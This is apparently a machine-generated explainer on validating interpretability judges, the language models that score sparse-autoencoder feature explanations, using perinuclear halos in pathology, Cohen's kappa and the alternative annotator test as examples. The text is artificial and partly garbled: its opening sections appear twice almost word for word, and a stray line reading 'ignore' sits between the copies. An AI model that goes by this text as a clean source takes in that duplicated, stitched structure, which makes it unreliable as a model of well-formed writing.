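# Validating interpretability judges when human raters lack the expertise to be ground truth

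## What is an interpretability judge, and what would it mean to validate one?

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. As a network processes a sentence or an image, each of its internal units takes on a number, called its activation, and researchers want to know which property of the input raises a given unit's activation. Large networks have far too many units for people to inspect one at a time, so since 2023 researchers have given much of the work to language models. One model writes a short description of what a unit responds to, and another model (or the same one, given a different task) scores how well the description fits. The scorer, whether a model or a person, is called an interpretability judge. Validating a judge means finding out whether its scores are correct, which requires right answers from a source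 other than the judge.

### Features and their explanations

The simplest unit to study is the neuron, a single value that the network computes in one of its layers. Neurons are hard to describe because one neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of input. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning them overlapping combinations of neurons. Each combination is a direction in the network's activation space. A feature is a neuron, or such a direction, that responds to some property of the input.

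The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc), most of whose entries are zero. Its decoder reconstructs x as x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec. Training pushes x̂ towards x and penalises or caps the number of non-zero entries in z. Each entry of z is called a latent and has its own direction in the decoder.

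One example comes from pathology, the study of diseased tissue. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) started with Virchow2, a network that turns each small patch of a tissue slide into 1,280 numbers. They trained an SAE on these numbers from more than 120 million patches, with at most 30 latents active per patch. Together, the active latents recovered over 80% of the variance in the original numbers. Around 10,000 latents were active on more than one patch in a thousand.

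Training does not label a latent, so a person or a language model has to look at the patches that make it fire and propose an explanation, which is a short description of what the latent responds to. For example, a hypothetical latent in a model like this one might fire on certain patches of cervical tissue, and a language model might explain it as "perinuclear halo". A perinuclear halo is a clear zone around the nucleus of a cell. Together with an enlarged, dark, irregular nucleus, it indicates a koilocyte, a cell that the human papillomavirus (HPV) has altered. A person without training who looks at the same patches sees pink and purple shapes with many pale gaps, and cannot tell which gaps are perinuclear halos.

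### How a judge scores an explanation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced automatic scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They ran text through GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and recorded each neuron's activation at every token (a word or piece of a word). They gave GPT-4 excerpts on which a neuron had fired strongly, along with the activations, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire at each token of an excerpt shown without activations. In this method, called simulation scoring, the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the method produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2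 XL, and just over 1,000 of them scored 0.8 or higher.

Simulation is expensive, and it tends to concentrate on excerpts where the feature fires, although a typical SAE feature is silent on more than 99.99% of text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed treating the explanation as a yes-or-no classifier instead. In detection scoring, the judge reads the explanation and a mix of excerpts, some of which activated the feature, and decides for each excerpt whether the feature fired anywhere in it. In fuzzing scoring, the judge sees excerpts with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens match the explanation. By their estimate, scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cost $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with $18,700 for token-by-token simulation.

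Researchers usually report results on either test as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating items that the judge accepts and the share of non-activating items that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, uses a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to show why both shares matter. The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. A simulator given the broad explanation can still achieve a high correlation. Detection penalises that explanation if the non-activating excerpts include other uses of "stop", but randomly drawn excerpts seldom do.

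Both designs remain in use in 2026. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists the two dominant systems as OpenAI's simulation and EleutherAI's Delphi, the software that runs detection and fuzzing. SAEBench, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes as the de facto standard test suite for SAEs, relies on detection. Researchers have mostly changed the models and the test items. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen model and a Mistral model each wrote descriptions and tested the other's. Some of the tests used harder negatives, which are excerpts where the feature doesn't fire but another feature with a similar direction does.

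Some newer designs rely less on a judge's reading of the data. For the input score in *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the researchers run them through the network to measure the feature's activation. Natural language autoencoders, which *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) credits to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rely even less on a judge's reading. One language model turns an activation into English, a second turns the English back into an activation, and the measure of success is how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.

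A score means little without a baseline. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) reconstructed which tokens the software had marked in 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features. Non-activating excerpts had 3.6 marks on average, and activating ones had 1.9. A rule that only counts marks, given how many the non-activating excerpts have, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the explanation. The language-model judges scored lower, at 0.838. Those judges did not appear to be counting marks, and Chen does not show that published rankings of features are wrong.

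### Activations and concept labels

A detection score compares a judge's answers with the feature's activations. The activations are very reliable data, because anyone with the network and the SAE can run a patch through them and read off the number. The concept label, however, records whether the named concept is present in the patch, so it has to come from someone who can recognise the concept. For "stop after don't", any reader of English can provide the label.

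The two are easy to confuse because the literature often calls the activations "ground truth". *DLM-Scope* (2026), for instance, scores interpretability by the judge's agreement with "ground-truth active labels", which come from an activation threshold. Those labels record whether the feature fired, not whether the patch or sentence shows what the explanation names.

The judge has to supply that missing piece itself. Given the words "perinuclear halo" and a patch, it must decide whether the patch contains a halo and predict firing accordingly, so the score depends on how well the judge recognizes halos as well as on the explanation. Suppose the halo feature fires on exactly those patches that contain a halo, which makes the explanation perfect. A judge that spots 60% of halos and correctly rejects 90% of the other patches will give the explanation a balanced accuracy of 0.75, and a researcher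 who sees only that score may well discard a correct explanation.

Errors in the opposite direction are harder to catch. Suppose the feature actually fires on any pale gap beside a nucleus, including gaps left by tissue shrinkage during slide preparation. A judge that mistakes every such gap for a halo will predict the activations perfectly and give a wrong explanation a perfect score. More activation data of the same sort would only confirm the result, so someone has to point out that some of those patches contain no halo. Feldhus and Kopf raise a related worry that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns more than the quality of the description.

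In pathology, that someone is normally a pathologist. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) named 69 of an SAE's 2,048 features after structures seen in prostate cancer, using outlines that three pathologists had drawn on each tissue sample. *Histoscope*, which presents a tool for inspecting pathology features, notes that few studies test such features against expert judgement.

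Halos also show why it matters to specify exactly which concept is at issue. *Koilocytes indicate a role for human papilloma virus in breast cancer* (2009) describes an excess of koilocyte diagnoses in cervical tissue, where cells look like koilocytes but no HPV genetic material is present. A molecular test can settle whether the virus is present, but not whether a patch shows a perinuclear halo, which is a claim about appearance.

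### Measuring agreement

Checking a judge therefore means comparing its answers with concept labels from another source, called the reference standard. The term comes from diagnostic medicine, where it refers to the best test available under reasonable conditions, which may still make mistakes. Suppose a pathologist and the judge each label the same 200 patches for perinuclear halos. The counts below are invented.

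| | Pathologist: halo | Pathologist: no halo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: halo | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Judge: no halo | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the judge identifies, 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of actual negatives it identifies, 162 of 180, or 90%. Both figures use the pathologist's column as the truth. Raw agreement is (12 + 162) / 200, or 87%, which is lower than the 90% a judge would reach by always answering "no halo".

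Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement would arise by chance if each party kept its own rate of yes answers but gave them independently of the other. The judge says "halo" for 15% of patches and the pathologist for 10%, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.78. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.41

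A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The judge that always answers "no halo" gets exactly 0.

Gaps this wide between raw agreement and kappa occur in real pathology. In *Independent Multicentre Validation of the 'Six‐Point' Model for Malignant Transformation Risk*, a study of precancerous changes in the mouth, observers agreed in 91% of cases on whether nuclei stained abnormally dark, yet kappa was 0.33, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.64. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.94 on the same data. I don't think any of the three numbers is wrong, but a reader who saw only kappa would think the observers much less reliable than a reader who saw only raw agreement or AC1.

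ignore

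## What is an interpretability judge, and what would it mean to validate one?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. As a network processes a sentence or an image, each internal unit takes on a number, called its activation, and researchers want to know which property of the input raises a given unit's activation. Large networks have too many units for people to inspect one at a time, so since 2023 researchers have given much of the work to language models. One model writes a short description of what a unit responds to, and another model (or the same one, given a different task) scores how well the description fits. An interpretability judge is the model or person that does this scoring. Validating a judge means finding out whether its scores are correct, which requires right answers from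 a source other than the judge.

### Features and their explanations

The simplest unit to study is the neuron, a single value that the network computes in one of its layers. Neurons are hard to describe because one neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of input. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents a vast number of concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. Each combination is a direction in the network's activation space. A feature is a neuron or direction that responds to some property of the input.

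The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc), most of whose entries are zero. Its decoder rebuilds x as x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping the number of non-zero entries in z small. The entries of z are called latents, and each has a direction in the decoder.

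One example comes from pathology, the study of diseased tissue. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) studied Virchow2, a network that turns each small patch of a tissue slide into 1,280 numbers. They trained an SAE on more than 120 million patches, with at most 30 latents active on each patch. These active latents recovered over 80% of the variance in the original numbers. Around 10,000 latents each fired on more than 0.1% of patches.

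Training does not label latents, so a person or a language model has to look at the patches that make a latent fire and propose an explanation, a short description of what the latent responds to. For example, a language model might give the explanation "perinuclear halo" for a hypothetical latent, in a model like this one, that fires on certain patches of cervical tissue. A perinuclear halo is a clear zone around a cell's nucleus. Together with an enlarged, dark, irregular nucleus, it marks a koilocyte, a cell that the human papillomavirus (HPV) has altered. An untrained person looking at the same patches sees pink and purple shapes with many pale gaps, and cannot tell which gaps are perinuclear halos.

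### How a judge scores an explanation

Automatic scoring of this kind began with Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They ran text through GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and recorded each neuron's activation at every token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-4 received excerpts on which a neuron had fired strongly, with the activations attached, and wrote an explanation of the neuron. It then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire at each token of an excerpt shown without activations. In this method, called simulation scoring, the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, which covers all 307,200 neurons in the model, just over 1,000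 had explanations that scored 0.8 or higher.

Simulation is expensive and tends to concentrate on excerpts where the feature fires, although a typical SAE feature is silent on more than 99.99% of text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed treating the explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection scoring, the judge reads the explanation and a set of excerpts, some of which activated the feature, and decides whether the feature fired anywhere in each one. In fuzzing scoring, some tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the tokens the explanation describes. They estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with $18,700 for token-by-token simulation.

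Researchers often report results on either test as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating items the judge accepts and the share of non-activating items it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, illustrates why both shares matter with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. A simulator given the broad explanation can still get a high correlation. Detection penalises the broad explanation if the non-activating excerpts include other uses of "stop", but randomly drawn excerpts seldom do.

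Both designs remain in use in 2026. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists OpenAI's simulation and EleutherAI's Delphi, the software that runs detection and fuzzing, as the two dominant systems. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calls SAEBench, which relies on detection, the de facto standard test suite for SAEs. Researchers have mostly changed the models and the test items. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen model and a Mistral model each wrote descriptions and tested the other's. Some of the test excerpts were harder negatives, in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction fires.

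Some newer designs rely less on a judge's reading of the data. For the input score in *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the researchers run them through the network and measure the feature's activations. Natural language autoencoders, which *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) credits to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, go further. One language model turns an activation into English, a second turns the English back into an activation, and the researchers measure how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.

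A judge's score means little without a baseline. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) reconstructed which tokens the software had marked in 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features. Non-activating excerpts carried 3.6 marks on average and activating ones 1.9. A rule that only counts marks, given the number that the non-activating excerpts carry, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the explanation, while the language-model judges reached only 0.838. The judges did not appear to be counting marks, and Chen does not show that published rankings of features are wrong.

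### Activations and concept labels

A detection score compares a judge's answers with the feature's activations, which are very reliable data because anyone with the network and the SAE can compute them by running a patch through both. The concept label records whether the named concept is present in the patch, so it has to come from someone who can recognise the concept. Any reader of English can do this for "stop after don't".

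The two are easy to confuse because papers often call the activations "ground truth". *DLM-Scope* (2026), for instance, scores interpretability as the judge's agreement with "ground-truth active labels" derived from an activation threshold. Those labels record whether the feature fired but not whether the text shows what the explanation names.

The judge has to supply that missing piece itself. Given the words "perinuclear halo" and a patch, it must decide whether the patch contains a halo before it can predict whether the feature fires, so its score depends on its ability to recognize halos as well as on the explanation. Suppose the feature fires on exactly the patches that contain a halo, which makes the explanation perfect. A judge that detects 60% of halos and correctly rejects 90% of the other patches will still give the explanation a balanced accuracy of 0.75, and a researcher who sees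 only that score may well discard a correct explanation.

Errors in the opposite direction are harder to catch. The feature might actually fire on any pale gap beside a nucleus, including gaps that open when tissue shrinks during slide preparation. A judge that labels every such gap a halo would then predict the activations perfectly and give a wrong explanation the top score. More activation data of the same kind would only confirm that result. To expose the error, someone has to point out that some of those patches contain no halo.

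In pathology, that person is normally a pathologist. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, named 69 of an SAE's 2,048 features after structures seen in prostate cancer, using outlines that three pathologists had drawn on each tissue sample. *Histoscope*, which presents a tool for inspecting pathology features, notes that few studies test such features against expert judgement.

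Halos also show why it helps to be exact about which concept is at issue. *Koilocytes indicate a role for human papilloma virus in breast cancer* (2009) describes an excess of koilocyte diagnoses in cervical tissue, where cells look like koilocytes but no HPV genetic material is present. A molecular test can determine whether the virus is present, but not whether a patch shows a perinuclear halo, which is a claim about appearance.

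### Measuring agreement

Checking a judge therefore means collecting concept labels from somewhere and comparing the judge's answers with them. The source of those labels is the reference standard. The term comes from diagnostic medicine, where it refers to the best test available under reasonable conditions, which may itself make mistakes. Suppose a pathologist labels 200 patches for perinuclear halos and the judge labels the same 200, with these invented counts:

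| | Pathologist: halo | Pathologist: no halo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: halo | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Judge: no halo | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the judge identifies, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of negative cases it identifies, here 162 of 180, or 90%. Both figures treat the pathologist's answers as the truth. Raw agreement is (12 + 162) / 200, or 87%, which is lower than the 90% a judge would reach by answering "no halo" every time.

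Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It asks how often the two would agree by chance if each kept its own rate of "halo" answers but gave them independently of the other. The judge answers "halo" for 15% of patches and the pathologist for 10%, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.78. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.41

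A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The judge that always answers "no halo" gets exactly 0.

Gaps this wide between raw agreement and kappa occur in real pathology. In *Independent Multicentre Validation of the 'Six‐Point' Model for Malignant Transformation Risk*, a study of precancerous changes in the mouth, observers agreed in 91% of cases on whether nuclei stained abnormally dark, yet kappa was 0.33, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.64. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.94 on the same data. The observers could seem excellent or poor depending on which number a reader saw.

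When answers are grades instead of yes or no, researchers usually report Pearson's correlation or Spearman's, which compares rank orders. Both ignore constant offsets, so a judge that rates every explanation one point too high can still correlate perfectly with the reference. *C²R* (2026) checked its judge, GPT-5-mini, against people and reports both a 97.3% match rate and a Pearson correlation of 0.74.

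The same work compared GPT-5-mini's scores with those of the larger GPT-5 and found correlations between 0.81 and 0.94. This is evidence of reliability, which is how consistently raters or repeated measurements agree. It does not establish validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, because two related models could agree closely by making the same mistakes. Chanin's audit of SAEBench tested the two properties separately. Five runs of SAEBench's automated interpretability score on one SAE, each with a different random seed, averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. To test validity, Chanin built SAEs on synthetic data whose true features were known, but had to leave this score out because the synthetic features have no English names for a judge to read.

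Researchers usually validate judges of language-model features against human ratings. Paulo and colleagues had human raters grade, from 1 to 4, how well explanations of 81 features fitted 700 excerpts of text. The Spearman correlation with the human grades was 0.69 for fuzzing scores, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Newer procedures, such as the alternative annotator test, which checks whether a judge can replace a human annotator, still rely on human annotations. This is reasonable for ordinary web text, since the raters can understand the excerpts.

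If lay raters replaced the pathologist in the table above, every formula would still work, but kappa would measure how closely the judge agrees with people who do not know what a halo looks like. A judge that shared their confusions would score well, and one that labelled every patch correctly would lose points wherever the raters had erred. In 2023, OpenAI raised the possibility of a harder case, neurons that stand for "single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for", where replacing the lay raters with pathologists would not help either. An agreement score is only as reliable as the reference behind it, and for a growing share of features it is unclear who or what that reference should be.

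## How do researchers validate these judges today?

Researchers usually check an interpretability judge by asking two or three people, often graduate students, to answer some of the same questions. They then report how closely those answers match the judge's. Some studies have instead recruited psychologists, pathologists or physicians, or collected ratings from large crowds, but the five studies below, from 2025 and 2026, all used small groups.

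### Five recent human checks

The five studies explain different parts of a network. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes what a feature does to a model's output as well as which inputs activate it. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits a single neuron's weights into several directions and describes each one. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) covers language models that send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, and explains which tokens go to which sub-network. *SAEExplainer* trains a model to turn a feature's direction directly into an explanation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to explain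 circuits, which are sets of network components that carry out a task together.

| Study | What the explanations describe | Human raters | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Features of two language models | Three graduate students | 100 features |
| Avrahamy and colleagues | Directions within a neuron's weights | Three annotators | 50 instances per task |
| Lasy and colleagues | Routing to sub-networks | Two raters per example | 150 examples |
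| *SAEExplainer* | SAE features | Three annotators | 50 features each |
| Khan and colleagues | Components of small circuits | Two computer science graduate students | 110 component explanations, 62 task descriptions |

These samples are much smaller than the sets the judges score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran their automatic evaluations on about 12,000 features, more than a hundred times the number in the human check. Small samples also make agreement rates imprecise. If a judge and a rater agree on 80% of 50 items, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

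Some human evaluations test the explanations rather than the judge. In *SAEExplainer*, annotators read an explanation and two texts with similar meanings, one that strongly activated the feature and one that did not activate it at all, and picked the one they thought had activated it. On average, they picked correctly for 43.67 of 50 features with the new method's explanations and 31 with the default explanations on Neuronpedia. Guessing would give 25. Because the correct answers came from measured activations, the result is evidence about the explanations, but it doesn't test GPT-5.4 mini, the model the study used for its automatic evaluations.

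### When two raters disagree with each other

Khan and colleagues checked their judges and published the agreement between their human raters, two graduate students, for each kind of question. Their agents studied 84 small networks that other researchers had built from known programs, so every component's role was known. For each component, an agent proposed a hypothesis, planned an experiment to test it and wrote a description of the component's role. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the results, and the lower grade counted. The students graded a subset by the same rubric, without knowing which model had produced each answer.

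| Question | Items | Kappa between the two humans | Kappa between humans and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the description of the component right? | 110 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Does the planned experiment test the hypothesis? | 110 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Is the description of the whole task right? | 62 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

For the first two questions, which had three possible grades, kappa is weighted to penalise two-grade disagreements more than one-grade ones. The right-hand column uses the lower human grade to represent the humans and the lower model grade to represent the judges.

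When the students graded a description, the interface showed them the correct answer, a reference note on what the component does, so they only had to decide whether two short texts meant the same thing. They had no such note for the experiments. In one case, an agent claimed that a component computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. It planned to replace the component's output with its average and see whether the network's answers changed. A change would show that the network needs the component, but several other mechanisms would pass the same test, so the plan counts as only partly sound under the rubric. Grading such a plan takes some skill in experimental design, and two people with machine-learning experience often disagreed.

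On this question, the judges agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other, which could be seen as support for replacing a human rater. Khan and colleagues still decided that the grades were too subjective to serve as an official metric, and they used human grades for their main comparison of experiment plans. Their decision seems right, given how unstable the human grades were.

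### The alternative annotator test

Researchers can call a kappa of 0.75 "substantial", but there is no set threshold above which a judge is good enough to use. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead proposes a yes-or-no test of whether the judge would represent a group of annotators about as well as a member of that group does.

The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items. It sets one annotator aside, then compares that person's label and the judge's label on each item with the labels of the remaining annotators. For yes-or-no labels, the annotator or the judge does better on an item by matching more of the remaining annotators, and ties count in favour of both.

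ρ_judge is the share of all items on which the judge did at least as well as the excluded annotator, and ρ_person is the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the judge. The two can add up to more than 1 because ties count toward both.

The judge does not have to come out ahead. Human labels cost more, so the test grants the judge an allowance, ε. The null hypothesis is that the judge falls short by at least that much:

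ρ_judge ≤ ρ_person − ε

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for annotators who are trusted experts, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. They also advise a smaller ε when annotators are unreliable. A larger ε gives the judge more leeway, so the judge gets the most leeway when it is compared with experts, who are the most expensive to hire.

A paired t-test then checks whether the data rule out the null hypothesis. With d as the average gap, ρ_person − ρ_judge, s as the standard deviation of the item-by-item gaps and n as the number of items, the statistic is

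t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

A strongly negative t means that the judge's shortfall, if it has one, is smaller than ε. The procedure repeats this test, setting aside each annotator in turn. Because running several tests raises the chance of a false positive, it applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which requires smaller p-values. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the judge succeeds, and a judge passes with a winning rate of at least 0.5. With three annotators, the judge therefore has to succeed against at least two.

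### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, three graduate students (Ann, Ben and Cara) and a judge each decide whether an explanation fits each of 100 excerpts.

- On 62 excerpts, all four agree.
- On 12, the students agree with one another and the judge disagrees.
- On 22, one student dissents and the judge sides with the other two. Ann is the dissenter on 2 of these, Ben on 8 and Cara on 12.
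- On 4, the judge sides with a lone dissenter.

We first set Ben aside and compare him and the judge with Ann and Cara. Ben does better on the 12 excerpts where he matches both of them and the judge matches neither. The judge does better on the 8 where Ben alone dissents, and they tie on the other 80. The judge therefore does at least as well as Ben on 88 excerpts, and Ben does at least as well as the judge on 92. The students count as skilled annotators, so ε is 0.15.

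| Annotator set aside | ρ_judge | ρ_person | Gap | p-value | Judge wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.085 | No |
| Ben | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.008 | Yes |
| Cara | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.0015 | Yes |

With three tests, the correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. The judge wins against Cara and Ben, so its winning rate is 2/3 and it passes. Yet it represented the group less well than Ann, by ten points, and Ben, by four, and only as well as Cara.

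The winning rate depends heavily on the allowance, ε. The same answers give a winning rate of 0 when ε is 0.1 and 1 when it is 0.2. Calderon and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied ε for four language models on ten real datasets. Nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and failed when it was below 0.05. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a researcher can justify, so readers should check the justification before considering the verdict.

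Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this test to justify their judge. They artificially raised a feature's activation and let the model write text, then did the same with two randomly chosen features. The judge, GPT-4o mini, read an explanation of the first feature and picked the set of texts that fitted it best. The researchers knew which set came from that feature, but the explanation might have been wrong, so they still needed people to judge which set best matched the explanation. Three graduate students made the same choice for 100 features. At an ε of 0.15, the judge had a winning rate of 1, with a reported p-value of 0.03.

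In a separate exercise, six graduate students rated explanations from three methods. Their ratings mostly followed the automatic scores, but one method did slightly worse than expected at describing a feature's effect on output. The researchers suggested that people struggle to notice subtle changes across many texts, and cited the annotator test as evidence that the judge had outperformed the humans. A winning rate of 1 with an allowance (ε) of 0.15 does not establish that by itself. For claims that a model outperforms people, Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0 and compare both the model and the people with known correct answers.

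### What a pass assumes

The test is a sensible quality check for everyday concepts, which ordinary readers can recognise. It needs only a few hundred labels in total, and it compares the judge with the people it would replace. It also gives researchers a stated criterion, where they might otherwise pick a threshold after seeing the results.

Rare concepts need more care, even with excellent raters. Suppose three pathologists label 100 patches and agree on every one, finding perinuclear halos in 10. A judge that always answers "no halo" ties with them on 90 patches and loses on 10. It passes with a winning rate of 1 at the ε of 0.2 suggested for experts, despite missing every halo. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem with imbalanced labels and offer a correction that gives rare answers more weight, which would make this judge fail.

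The test also assumes that the annotators, as a group, know the subject. Calderon and colleagues assume that the true labels are unavailable and use the annotators' collective answers instead. They prove that a judge that always copies the majority vote on yes-or-no or other categorical labels gets the best possible result, a ρ_judge of 1 against every annotator, even where the majority is wrong.

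Reporting how well the annotators agree, as Calderon and colleagues advise, guards against careless or inconsistent raters. It protects less well against several raters making the same mistake on the same items. In the simulations behind the test, annotators err independently, so the majority is usually right when the annotators are reasonably accurate. But untrained raters who all mistook the same pale gaps for halos would show excellent agreement.

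In one of the ten datasets, six undergraduates had scored images of skin lesions for features related to melanoma, such as asymmetry and irregular borders. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed with a winning rate of 1 against them. This supports using the model in place of another undergraduate on the project, but it doesn't show whether a dermatologist would give the same scores.

Calderon and colleagues recommend expert annotators wherever possible and offer a variant of their test for researchers who can recruit only one. The expert labels a small set of items, and the test measures whether the judge or a non-expert matches those labels more closely. This variant treats the expert's answers as the truth, and a judge can still look good only because the non-experts label poorly.

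## What happens to a judge's score when the reference raters lack the knowledge?

Lay raters' mistakes can lower a knowledgeable judge's score and raise the score of a judge that makes the same mistakes. A researcher can calculate the size of both effects. Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a new test against an older, imperfect one, and their formulas also work for interpretability judges.

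### A judge that knows more than the raters

Suppose that 200 of 2,000 patches of cervical tissue contain a perinuclear halo, a prevalence of 10%. A panel of lay raters gives one answer per patch, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. The judge scores 0.90 on both measures, so it finds more of the halos. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the judge is as likely to find a halo the raters missed as one they found, and its false alarms are equally unrelated to theirs.

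| | Patches | Raters answer "halo" | Judge agrees | Raters answer "no halo" | Judge agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halo present | 200 | 140 | 126 | 60 | 6 |
| No halo | 1,800 | 90 | 9 | 1,710 | 1,539 |
| Total | 2,000 | 230 | 135 | 1,770 | 1,545 |

A researcher who has only the raters' answers sees only the bottom row. The judge appears to have a sensitivity of 135/230, or 0.59, and a specificity of 1,545/1,770, or 0.87.

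Most of the drop in the judge's score comes from the 90 patches that the raters wrongly labelled "halo". The raters made this mistake on only 5% of the patches without halos, but those patches outnumber the ones with halos nine to one, so 39% of the raters' "halo" labels are wrong. The judge correctly rejects 81 of the 90, and each rejection counts as a missed halo.

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derived the general formulas. With π for the prevalence, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and the subscripts J and R for the judge and the reference raters, they are:

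apparent sensitivity = [π·Se_R·Se_J + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_R)(1 − Sp_J)] / [π·Se_R + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_R)]

apparent specificity = [π(1 − Se_R)(1 − Se_J) + (1 − π)·Sp_R·Sp_J] / [π(1 − Se_R) + (1 − π)·Sp_R]

The sensitivity formula divides the share of items that both the raters and the judge label positive by the share that the raters label positive. The specificity formula does the same for negative labels.

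The results depend heavily on prevalence. If 1% of the patches contained halos, the same judge and raters would produce an apparent sensitivity of 0.20. At 50%, the apparent sensitivity would be 0.85, but the apparent specificity would drop to 0.71. In many interpretability studies, researchers choose the mix of test items, so two studies could report very different figures for the same judge.

### A judge that shares the raters' mistakes

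Suppose another judge gives the same answer as the raters on every patch. It misses 30% of the halos, but its score against the raters is perfect.

| Judge | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Kappa with raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Knowledgeable | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Same answers as the raters | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

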